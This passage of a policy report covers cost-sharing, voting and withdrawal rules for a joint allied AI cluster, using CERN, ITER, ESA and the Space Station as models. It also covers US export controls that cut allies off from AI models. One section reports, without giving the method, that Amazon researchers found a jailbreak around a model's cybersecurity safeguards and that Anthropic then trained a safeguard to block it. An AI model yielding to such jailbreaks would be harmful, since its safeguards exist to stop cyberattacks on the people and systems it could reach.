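CERN bases each member's contribution on the country's average income over three years. In 2026 its members owe a total of CHF 1.23 billion (about €1.3 billion), according to CERN. Germany pays the most, CHF 252 million or 20.4 percent, and Estonia the least, CHF 2 million or 0.17 percent. When one country can't pay, the others make up the difference. CERN waived Ukraine's contribution of about CHF 1 million for the year and divided the cost among the member states in proportion to their shares, which added roughly CHF 200,000 to Germany's bill (CERN, 2026).

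Under this formula a country pays the same however much its scientists use the laboratory, so it has an incentive to use it as much as possible. That works well enough in physics because thousands of people can study data from the same collisions. Countries with few particle physicists get less for their money. Spain left in 1969, largely because of the cost, and rejoined in 1983.

### Fixed shares and finished parts at ITER

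ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Europe pays 45.6 percent of the construction cost and each of the others 9.1 percent, according to ITER, and they deliver about nine-tenths of this as components instead of cash:

payment = fixed share × agreed value of the whole machine

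Because it hosts the reactor, France pays about a fifth of Europe's share, which is as much as the American contribution. Once the reactor is running, the shares will change to 34 percent for Europe, 13 percent each for Japan and the United States, and 10 percent each for the rest.

ITER values every component in its own accounting currency, the ITER Unit of Account. A member that delivers a magnet gets the agreed credit for it, whatever the magnet cost to make. Governments like this arrangement because they can spend the money at home and their companies learn to build fusion equipment. The governments also bear the risk of rising costs. Europe originally expected its share to cost about €2.7 billion and later raised the estimate to €6.6 billion.

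The parts also have to fit together. Europe and South Korea make different sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel, a steel chamber several storeys high. In 2022 ITER disclosed that the edges of some sections were too uneven to weld together as planned, and that cooling pipes on the heat shields had cracked. Repairs took years. In 2024 the director-general presented a new schedule that moved full fusion operation from 2035 to 2039 and added about €5 billion to the cost. The pandemic and the difficulty of the engineering also contributed to the delay, but ITER's managers had limited power over factories that worked for seven different governments.

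Assembly and repairs on site also need cash. In 2023 ITER recorded €541 million in cash contributions and only €82 million in kind.

A joint AI cluster would have a similar problem if each member supplied hardware from its favorite company, because software written for one maker's chips has to be adapted to run on another's. Land, electricity and staff would be safer contributions in kind.

### Optional programs and fair return at ESA

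All ESA members contribute to its science program and basic activities in proportion to national income, with no state required to pay more than 25 percent. But most of the money goes to optional programs such as rockets and Earth observation, and members choose how much to put into each one, as ESA's *Funding* explains. ESA's budget is €8.26 billion in 2026, according to Forrester (2026), in *ESA*, and The Space Review puts the compulsory part at about 20 percent of the budget.

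payment = income share × compulsory budget + the member's pledges to optional programs

This lets a country spend heavily on its priorities. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) lists the pledges from the last ministerial meeting. Poland put €55 million into the first phase of a new program for security-related satellite images, more than France, Germany and Italy combined, and the program raised two-thirds more than its target. The much larger exploration program, which covers human spaceflight, the Moon and Mars, fell €797 million short of its €3.77 billion target. A joint cluster funded by voluntary pledges could likewise end up a fifth smaller than planned.

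ESA members also expect contracts for their companies in proportion to what they pay, a principle known as fair return. ESA measures it with a return coefficient:

return coefficient = member's share of contracts ÷ member's share of contributions

The ideal coefficient is 1. ESA can never set the minimum below 0.8 under its founding convention, which Slovenia's official gazette printed in English in *Zakon o ratifikaciji Konvencije o ustanovitvi Evropske vesoljske agencije (MKEVA)* (Uradni list RS, 2024). If a country is heading below the minimum, the director-general has to propose a remedy, which takes precedence over the normal rules for awarding contracts. Suppose a French company offers to build an instrument for €100 million and a Belgian one for €110 million. If Belgium's coefficient is 0.75, ESA may have to choose the Belgian company and pay €10 million more.

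Fair return makes parliaments more willing to fund ESA, since much of the money comes back as jobs. But it raises prices and spreads work among too many suppliers. Companies in 13 countries build the Ariane 6 rocket, which first flew in 2024, four years late. Fair return was one of several causes of the delay. Mario Draghi's 2024 report recommended phasing the rule out.

CERN uses a milder version. It calls a member state "poorly balanced" if its return coefficient for supply contracts is below 1, according to *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses*. A company from such a country can win a contract if its bid is close to the lowest one and it agrees to match that price, so CERN spreads the work without paying extra.

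### Services for use on the Space Station

The Space Station's partners each paid for their own modules and share the cost of running the station as a whole. A 1998 agreement between NASA and ESA (1998) divides the power, crew time and other resources outside the Russian section. The United States gets 76.6 percent, Japan 12.8 percent, Europe 8.3 percent and Canada 2.3 percent. Each partner owes the same percentage of the common running costs, and can pay with services:

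cash owed = share of use × common running costs − agreed value of services

If the common costs of the International Space Station came to $1 billion in a year, Europe would owe $83 million. It has mostly paid by flying cargo to the station and building the service module for NASA's Orion spacecraft. Europe's share of the resources and costs began only when its Columbus laboratory was working in orbit. Partners can also trade their shares, or sell them and keep the money.

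Europe gives up 49 percent of the space in Columbus, its laboratory on the International Space Station, in return for power and other resources from its partners. NASA gets 46.7 percent and Canada, which built the station's robotic arm, gets 2.3 percent. In return for NASA's launch of Columbus, Europe built two connecting modules for the station, which kept the money with European companies.

ESA acknowledges that barter made it dependent on NASA's plans. NASA changed the design of the two connecting modules more than once, and then canceled the X-38, a prototype rescue vehicle that ESA was contributing to. The loss of the shuttle Columbia grounded NASA's fleet, and ESA's Columbus laboratory did not reach the station until 2008.

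GAO's *Space Station* (1999), a report by the US Congress's auditors, warned that letting partners barter services instead of paying cash might not reduce the money NASA needed. NASA could use a European cargo flight, for example, but would still need cash to pay its engineers.

### Dividing €30 billion among five states

Suppose Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands jointly build a €30 billion cluster. France hosts it and could provide the land, the grid connection and four years of electricity, together worth about €2 billion. The other €28 billion pays for buildings and equipment. At the Abu Dhabi price, that would buy about 840 megawatts, enough for some 420,000 chips.

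CERN's 2026 scale is a convenient measure of national income. The shares by expected use are invented for this example: 30 percent of the hours each for Britain and France, which have larger AI industries, 20 percent for Germany, 12 percent for the Netherlands and 8 percent for Italy.

| State | By national income | By expected use | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €9.7 billion (32%) | €6.0 billion (20%) | €6.0 billion |
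| Britain | €7.2 billion (24%) | €9.0 billion (30%) | €6.0 billion |
| France | €6.2 billion (21%) | €9.0 billion (30%) | €6.0 billion |
| Italy | €4.6 billion (15%) | €2.4 billion (8%) | €6.0 billion |
| Netherlands | €2.4 billion (8%) | €3.6 billion (12%) | €6.0 billion |

No rule is the cheapest for more than three of the five members. Equal shares are cheapest for Britain and France, but the Netherlands would then pay two and a half times as much as under the income rule, its cheapest option. Italy would pay least if members paid for expected use. Germany would save €3.7 billion by avoiding the income rule.

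The outcome also depends on how the members divide the hours. If they paid by income but used the machine as they expected to, Italy would pay about €570 million for each percent of the hours, Germany about €490 million and the Netherlands only €200 million.

Paying for expected use avoids this, but it gives every government a reason to forecast low and ask for more hours later. The simplest remedy is to limit each member to the hours it has paid for, as EuroHPC does with its paying states. If members could also sell hours, as Space Station partners can, a bad forecast would matter less. Under the income rule, Italy would have about 7 percent of the machine to spare, or roughly 270 million GPU-hours a year, which would sell for about $670 million at $2.50 an hour.

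France's €2 billion contribution could count in two ways. If the others credit it in full, France still owes €6.2 billion under the income rule but pays only €4.2 billion of that in cash, and nobody else's bill changes. Alternatively, France could provide the €2 billion in return for hosting, and all five states would share the remaining €28 billion by income. France's total would then rise to about €7.7 billion, while Germany would save about €650 million and the Netherlands €160 million.

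ITER is a precedent for charging the host extra. Europe won the site from Japan in 2005 partly by agreeing to pay Japanese companies to make about a tenth of the machine.

France could reply that its most valuable contribution is speed. If it could connect the site a year sooner than anyone else, the earlier opening would be worth $4.6 billion (€4 billion) at the Carnegie Endowment's rate, twice as much as the land and electricity. The members would have to agree on this value before choosing the site, because afterward France would have a much stronger bargaining position.

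### Why chips need different rules

Chips need replacing far sooner than particle accelerators do. If 80 percent of the €28 billion goes on equipment, replacing it every four years will cost €5.6 billion a year, over four times what CERN's members pay for the whole laboratory each year. Electricity adds about €440 million a year. If governments make only the first payment, the machine they share will soon be outdated.

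The chips' rapid aging also affects what new members should pay. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires new members to contribute toward equipment that existing members have already bought, and the council sets the amount. ESA bases its entry charge on the current value of its assets, which suits chips better. If the equipment loses value evenly over four years, a state that takes a tenth of it after two years should pay €1.1 billion, half the original price of that tenth.

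Fair return would do little for the members because most of the equipment comes from American companies and their Asian suppliers. Only about €5.6 billion of the €28 billion would go to companies in the five countries. ESA's coefficient measures only how members divide the contracts among themselves, so every member could have a perfect 1 and still get back only about 20 cents in contracts for every euro spent on buildings and equipment.

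Even that would be hard to spread evenly, since much of the work is pouring concrete and laying cables in France. Under the income rule, a minimum coefficient of 0.8 for the other four would require their companies to win about €3.6 billion of the €5.6 billion, leaving no more than €2 billion for French companies. The project would have to bring in builders from abroad at extra cost or drop the rule.

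Demand for computing time has no natural limit either. An astronomer needs a telescope for a certain number of nights, but an AI team that gets twice as many GPU-hours can train a larger model or run more experiments. If hours are free, members will ask for more than the machine can provide. One answer is to divide the purchase price by income and charge for running costs by the hour:

payment = income share × purchase price + share of hours × running costs

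Poorer states could then afford to join, and every member would have a reason not to waste computing hours. The hourly charge would have to cover part of the cost of the next chips as well as electricity, because electricity alone is too cheap to discourage waste.

### One state, one vote, or votes by payment

CERN and ESA give each member one vote, though ESA members can't vote on matters that concern only programs they haven't joined. ITER's members try to reach a consensus, and if that fails, they hold a vote weighted by financial contribution, as Intelsat's members did. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) requires unanimity to change the total budget or the cost shares.

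If the five states paid by income, the outvoted states would find it hard to accept either equal votes or votes weighted by payment. With one vote each, France, Italy and the Netherlands could outvote Germany and Britain on any decision that needed a simple majority, while paying only 44 percent of the cost. With weighted votes, Germany and Britain would have 56 percent and could make those decisions by themselves.

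If decisions needed a two-thirds majority and each state had one vote, four of the five would have to agree, so Italy and the Netherlands could block a decision together. With weighted votes they could not, because they would have only 23 percent between them. Germany, with 32 percent, would fall just short of a veto.

ESA combines the two methods when members decide whether to start a new phase of an optional program. Two-thirds of the participating states have to agree, and together they have to contribute two-thirds of the money. In the five-state project, this rule would stop Germany and Britain from acting alone and the three smaller contributors from spending the larger ones' money. It would suit big decisions such as buying the next generation of chips but be too slow for choosing which experiment to run next week.

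Members can divide computing hours in proportion to what each pays, even if they do not divide votes that way. A small state might accept 8 percent of the hours if it had an equal vote on safety rules and new members, and a large state could accept that equal vote if nobody could vote away the hours it had paid for.

### Late payment and withdrawal

The four projects treat members that pay late or leave quite differently.

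| Project | Late payment | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | Loses its vote when it owes more than this year's and last year's dues combined | Takes effect at the end of the year after notice, subject to any minimum commitment |
| ITER | The treaty sets no automatic penalty | Not for the first ten years; still owes its share of construction; the host can't leave |
| ESA | Loses its vote when it owes more than this year's dues | Still owes its share of spending already approved |
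| Space Station | Must notify and consult its partners | One year's notice; Canada must leave its equipment usable, and receives compensation if it hands it over |

Even a treaty can't force a parliament to approve money. Article 15 of the Space Station treaty, reproduced in JAXA's *Article 15 Funding*, makes every partner's financial obligations subject to "the availability of appropriated funds". ITER faced this problem when the US Congress cut the American contribution for 2008 from a planned $160 million to about $11 million.

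CERN's rule would be far too lenient for a cluster. A member could miss two years of payments, half the useful life of the chips, before losing its vote. If Germany paid a year late under the income rule, the project would lack almost a third of its money when it needed to place its orders. It would be better to suspend a late payer's computing hours within weeks and sell them to cover the debt. Members could also set up a reserve so that a late payment would not delay the chips.

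ESA's rule on rising costs would need changing too. A state can leave an optional program without the others' consent if costs rise more than 20 percent above the agreed budget. For a €30 billion cluster the threshold would be €36 billion, and a rise in chip prices could easily push costs past that. ESA's participating states can agree unanimously at the start that any state that leaves must still pay its full share of the original budget. That would give a chip supplier or a bank much more confidence in the project.

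Upfront payments can also discourage members from leaving. Suppose the Netherlands pays its €2.4 billion at the start and loses all its remaining hours if it withdraws. If the machine loses value evenly over four years, leaving after one year would cost the Netherlands €1.8 billion, but after three years only €600 million. The deterrent is weakest just before the members have to pay for new chips, when they are most likely to want to leave.

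The project could avoid that low point by replacing a quarter of the chips every year. Once that cycle was established, the Netherlands would always have between €900 million and €1.5 billion tied up in the machine. But the cluster would contain four generations of chips, and the slower ones could hold back a large training run. Alternatively, the states could pay for the next purchase two years early and keep the money in a joint fund, with no refund for a state that leaves.

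A host that leaves is a special case because it could keep the machines. ESA's convention requires a departing member to compensate the agency for any property lost on its territory. Under a similar rule, France would owe the project about €11 billion if it left after two years and kept equipment that had cost €22.4 billion. The other members would get the money only if France obeyed a ruling to pay, and they would still have to find another cluster.

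Losing the largest partner can end a project even if everyone else stays. US lawmakers moved to cancel Mars Sample Return, a joint US-European mission to bring Martian rocks to Earth. An ESA director then said Europe could not afford the full mission alone, according to Payload's *ESA Outlines a Busy Year Ahead*. ESA is now looking for other uses for its contribution.

Locked-in money is most useful when the temptation to leave is smaller, such as when a new government is looking for savings. It would do much less to keep a member from leaving for an offer from Washington. The extra tariffs that South Korea avoided could have cost about $13 billion a year, many times what the Netherlands would lose by leaving the cluster.

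## Who can grant or cut off access

States that share a cluster can bind each other with contracts and withdrawal penalties, but outsiders such as chipmakers, utilities and the US government can also stop the cluster. Access can end quickly, as it did in June 2026 when the United States barred foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from the two newest models of the American developer Anthropic.

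### Who controls each layer

| Layer | Who can refuse | Main legal basis | When users feel a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sale | US Commerce Department; chipmakers | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Over months or years, as existing chips become outdated |
| Chip servicing and software | Chip and server makers; Commerce | Support contracts and software licenses; export rules | Over weeks to years, as parts fail and software ages |
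| Cloud account | Cloud operator; US Treasury, through sanctions | Service contract; International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Within minutes or days |
| Model service | Developer or cloud company; Commerce, by a disputed reading of the law | Terms of service; export rules | Within minutes or hours |
| Transfer of weights | Developer; probably Commerce | License agreement; export rules on technology | Existing copies keep working, but new versions stop coming |
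| Electricity | Grid operator; host government | Connection agreement; energy and emergency laws | At once, or when backup fuel runs out |
| Physical entry | Site owner; host government | Property and emergency laws | At once for staff; later for users, if machines need repair |

Installed chips are the hardest to cut off remotely. Nvidia has said its GPUs contain no kill switches, so an owner could generally keep using them with the software it already had. But large clusters need frequent repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the work about once every three hours.

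Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). If a tenth of its chips failed each year and Noetra could not replace them, about 20,000 would still work after three years. Losing software updates might cause trouble sooner, because security flaws would go unrepaired.

A cloud customer can lose its account much faster. In 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, who then lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself. European sanctions can have similar effects. That July, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner with a Russian shareholder, after the EU sanctioned the refiner. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara went to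 court.

The host country mostly controls electricity and physical entry, so the United States has this control over AI infrastructure that allies finance in America. A 2025 Texas law, for example, requires large new data centers to cut their electricity use during grid emergencies. Backup generators typically have enough fuel for a day or two.

A host state can also take control of a company, but that may not keep its business running. In 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to gain power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers ran short of chips. A state that seized an American-owned data center would get the building and machines, but could lose access to spare parts, software updates and models.

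### How US law reaches abroad

The Commerce Department can require an export license for a particular product, destination, buyer or use. It can change these requirements by regulation, without a vote in Congress. Most allies can buy AI chips without a license because Commerce currently chooses not to require one.

Some goods made outside the United States also need an American license. The foreign direct product rules cover certain items made with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC uses American tools to make AI chips in Taiwan, so the rules could cover a chip it makes even if a European company designed it. The Commerce Department decides which buyers and destinations the rules cover, and today it mainly targets China and other adversaries.

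Commerce can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which it doesn't have to publish. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before announcing broader rules. In 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, a chip designed to meet earlier limits on sales to China, needed a license, but it later reversed the decision.

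Renting chips is usually easier than importing them. The US Commerce Department does not treat cloud computing as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026), so companies in countries that face chip restrictions can often rent the same chips in other countries. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) warns, however, that Americans who support some of this work may need a license.

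The Remote Access Security Act would let the US Commerce Department restrict foreign persons' remote use of chips and other items under US jurisdiction. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted by the end of July. Its sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips abroad, but the bill does not name the countries it would cover. A researcher in Milan using the LUMI-AI supercomputer in Finland could be covered if the machine's AMD chips came under US jurisdiction. Commerce would still have to write a rule covering such users, but allies have good reason to seek an exemption while Congress is considering the bill.

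The US government can also demand data that American companies store abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider that receives a valid warrant must hand over data it controls, wherever it is stored. Congress passed the law after Microsoft fought a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. A provider can ask a court to cancel a demand that conflicts with the law of a country that has a suitable agreement with Washington, such as Britain or Australia. These orders threaten the privacy of a customer's data but don't shut down the customer's service.

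### The 2025 rule that sorted countries into tiers

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Germany and France, could receive advanced chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none. Every other country had a basic limit of about 50,000 H100 equivalents through 2027, although approved companies and governments could receive more.

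Seventeen of the EU's 27 members, including Poland and Portugal, were in the middle tier. A single planned EU gigafactory would have needed about five times a country's basic limit. American cloud companies could apply for a general approval to build in middle-tier countries if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. The rule thus gave American companies an advantage over middle-tier states that wanted to buy their own machines.

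The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The decision also removed a planned control on exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models. The United States has since negotiated individual agreements with countries such as the UAE. These agreements can be more generous than the rule, but their terms are harder for other countries to predict.

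### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organizations in Project Glasswing, its cyber defense program. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked dangerous cybersecurity work and a good deal of harmless work.

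Amazon researchers found a way around some of these safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then alerted senior US officials, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an order. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a license to provide either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and could face civil and criminal penalties for disobeying. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access.

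Commerce issued the order as an is-informed letter, which it had never before used to cut off a frontier model worldwide. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American goods and technology from military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

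Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality in real time. It therefore suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed online. The shutdown also affected products that sent requests to Fable automatically, so Greenberg Traurig advised companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to find every internal tool and AI agent that might use the suspended models.

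On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved group as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable remained unavailable until Commerce lifted all the controls on June 30, and it returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

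Foreign organizations waited longer for Mythos 5. Ending an export ban makes access legal again but doesn't oblige the company to provide it. When Fable returned, Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners with the US government. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The agency still did not have the newer Mythos 5.1.

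### The security reasons and the legal dispute

iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick said there was an unacceptable risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models. The government believed that a "jailbreak", a method of getting around a model's safeguards, could make Fable useful to attackers. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* also cites reports that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Officials told Axios that Anthropic had not taken the warnings seriously enough.

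The danger was plausible because Anthropic itself had restricted Mythos over its hacking abilities, and Fable used the same model with safeguards. But in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called a worldwide recall an excessive response to a narrow jailbreak. It later found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

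Anthropic then trained an additional safeguard that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. White House adviser David Sacks had already said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and release Fable again, according to InfoQ (2026). The fear of jailbreaks explains why officials wanted a fix, but it does less to justify a ban based on nationality. Such a ban might miss a Chinese spy using a stolen American identity, and it stopped a British bank from using the model to protect its own systems.

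Using a model also may not count as an export. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software generally did not count as one, provided no technology or source code was transferred. Fable users never received the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible government argument that access is equivalent to a transfer because users can distill a model from its answers. It finds the argument weak because export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as an export of its source code, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct that code from it.

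An American legal technology company with staff in Canada sued over the order but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The case ended without a ruling on Commerce's powers, and a company that ignored a similar letter would be taking a serious legal risk.

Washington has also influenced releases without using export controls. On June 26 OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for releasing frontier models but did not publish it, so foreign governments must now plan without being able to read the rules. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues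 that companies can hardly treat such requests as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic.

### How allied governments responded

The British government lobbied for an exemption from the US export controls on Anthropic, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The European Commission said the controls should not discriminate, as reported in Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The controls also affected partner countries' security teams that were using the models for defense, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

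Leaders at the G7 summit in France that week discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, as Stargardter (2026) reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. President Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might switch it off at any moment. The risk of losing sales gives the United States a reason to use this power sparingly, but it didn't prevent the June order.

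Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to learn from the episode and diversify. Companies began signing backup contracts for open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Earlier in June, the European Commission had already proposed measures to strengthen European chips, AI and cloud services, and the order made them more urgent.

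### What the order shows about installed chips

The June order shows that the US government can cut allied users off from a remotely served model within hours, without a new law or advance notice. Hosting the model in an allied country would not have preserved access, because the license requirement also covered transfers within a foreign country. If Emirati ministries had been using Fable on Stargate UAE's servers, they would have lost access too.

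Lutnick's letter did not restrict the use of chips, however. Britain's Isambard-AI and any cloud customer renting GPUs could still train and run other models. The episode provides no evidence that Washington can remotely disable a chip in an allied data center, or that it would try to. But a much broader order could affect installed chips by stopping American companies from repairing them or updating their software.

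### What treaties and contracts could protect

A treaty could, in principle, cover every layer that the United States controls. It could promise allies the same access to chips and models as American customers, continued servicing for chips they already own, and notice before a cutoff. No ally has a guarantee this broad. The United States would probably insist on an exception for national security, the reason Lutnick gave in June. Even so, a 90-day notice period would give a hospital time to test another model before losing the one it used.

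AUKUS is a limited precedent. In 2024 the United States exempted much of its defense trade with Australia and Britain from individual licenses, but kept a list of excluded technologies. Both partners had to show that their export controls were comparable to American ones. Allies that wanted similar treatment for AI would probably have to accept tighter rules on who could use the models and where the chips could go.

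A sovereign cloud contract puts cloud services under local legal or operational control. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, has a separate European company, staff in the EU and systems designed to run without the rest of Amazon. Amazon still owns it, so the US government could put pressure on the parent company. Bleu, a French provider that Orange and Capgemini own and operate, sells Microsoft cloud services. It is less exposed than Amazon's cloud to an order to close an account, but it still needs Microsoft's software.

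Microsoft promised in 2025 to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud services, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. The copies could keep a cloud running for some time after a cutoff, but they would not include later security updates. Privacy is harder to guarantee. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not promise that US authorities would never obtain French data without France's agreement.

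A local operator can protect a customer's account without relying on an American cloud company, as EuroHPC's host centers already do for scientific users. But an operator that buys American chips may have to accept conditions on who can use them, and it could lose future deliveries if it breaks those conditions. Reserved computing hours give a state priority over other customers. They are less useful in a dispute with the US government, because an American operator would have to obey a lawful order to cut off access regardless of its contract. Hours on a machine that the allies own and operate would be safer, though the host country could still close the building.

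### Local copies and spare chips

An ally's best protection against losing a model service is a copy of the weights on its own computers. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up a terabyte. Eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips have more than twice that much memory, so a ministry could run one copy on a small system, though serving millions of people would take many more chips.

Governments would need the developer's agreement to hold a copy of a closed model's weights. Anthropic or OpenAI would worry about theft, and the Commerce Department would have a stronger legal case for blocking the transfer than it had for blocking access to Fable. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that access to weights probably counts as a release of technology. Allies could also store jointly trained models if their agreement gave each member a copy.

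Once the weights are in an allied data center, a later order to the developer can't erase them, but it can stop updates, and the model will gradually fall behind. The allied government also needs enough working chips to run the model. Brookings suggests that middle powers buy reserves of chips together, make sure their software can move between suppliers, and keep open-weight models as a fallback. A reserve would protect against failed parts and delayed deliveries for a few years, but a large one would be wasteful because stored chips become outdated.

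### What membership of Pax Silica offers

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to strengthen supply chains for AI, from minerals and chips to infrastructure and models. It had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined in late June. Membership could help allies plan production together and reduce their exposure to Chinese pressure over minerals, but it does not guarantee them chips, cloud services or models. Japan and South Korea had joined before the June order, and their users still lost access to Fable along with everyone else.

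Pax Silica membership might also restrict members' plans for independent capacity. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter. According to Brookings, the draft told governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organization, but it did not name China. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. If Washington adopted that language and interpreted it broadly, it could tell Japan or Germany that a joint laboratory without the United States was incompatible with membership.

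## Who owns and holds the trained models

Every member of a joint laboratory would have good reason to ask for a local copy of the weights, because the copy would still work after a cutoff. Each copy would also be another target for theft. The founders would also have to settle who owns the model, which is a separate question from who holds the weights.

### What there is to share

Weights let a member run the model, adapt it and keep a copy as insurance. Training code helps a member make the next model only if it also has suitable data and a large cluster. Data is often the hardest thing to pass on, because a hospital or publisher may have allowed only the laboratory to use its records. Research knowledge, such as which experiments failed, is mostly in the staff's heads, so a departing member keeps whatever its researchers have learned.

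The laboratory may also earn income from licenses and paid access. Juijn and colleagues suggest sharing this income through a shareholder system that benefits smaller countries but still rewards larger ones for investing more. If five states divided a €1 billion profit in proportion to national income, as in the earlier cost example, Germany would get about €320 million and the Netherlands €80 million. A state with many AI companies might willingly give up an €80 million share for the right to build products on the weights.

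### Legal rights and working copies

Owning a model's weights means having the legal right to decide who may use them, while holding them means having a copy one can run. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Meta demanded that websites take them down, but copies kept circulating.

The owner of a model's weights has limited legal protection. Copyright may not cover weights, because a computer produces them, so developers rely heavily on contracts and trade secret law. A contract doesn't bind a stranger who downloads a leaked file, and EU law protects a trade secret only if its holder took reasonable steps to keep it secret.

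One party can also own a model while another holds it, without any theft. Suppose a French company trains a model on LUMI, the EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland. Under LUMI's terms of use (2026), the company keeps its rights in the model, but the files are on machines run by CSC, the Finnish host center. CSC can suspend an account without notice if it has good reason to suspect a breach of the terms. After an account closes, the user has 90 days to ask for a copy, and CSC promises only a "reasonable effort" to provide one. CSC doesn't guarantee backups either, so the company could lose the model's files while keeping its rights in the model.

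Partners who train a model together may own it jointly. The European Science Foundation's *Guidelines for addressing intellectual property challenges* (2025) apply joint ownership to results when nobody can separate the partners' contributions. A trained model fits this description well because every batch of data adjusts the same weights.

According to Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg, Horizon Europe's rules let each co-owner of a joint result license it to others after giving 45 days' notice, unless the owners have agreed otherwise. Applied to a frontier model, this rule could let one member license the weights to an outside company against the others' wishes. The founders would need to replace it before training began.

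### What EuroHPC asks of its users

EuroHPC doesn't claim the models trained on its supercomputers, but it expects most users to be open about their work. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* describes this as making results available for open access. The 2021 regulation, published on EUR-Lex, refers to "disseminating knowledge gained" on the machines. On a plain reading, publishing a good research paper without the model's weights could satisfy that wording.

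Winners of an earlier EuroHPC competition had to train a model with at least 30 billion weights, then either release it under an open license for non-commercial use or publish their findings, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. A team that published its findings therefore did not have to release its model.

The winner of the competition that opened in February 2026 can use up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year, and the European Commission expects open models in return. In June it chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) says that the model will cover all 24 official EU languages and be openly available. Anyone, including European governments, will therefore be able to keep a copy.

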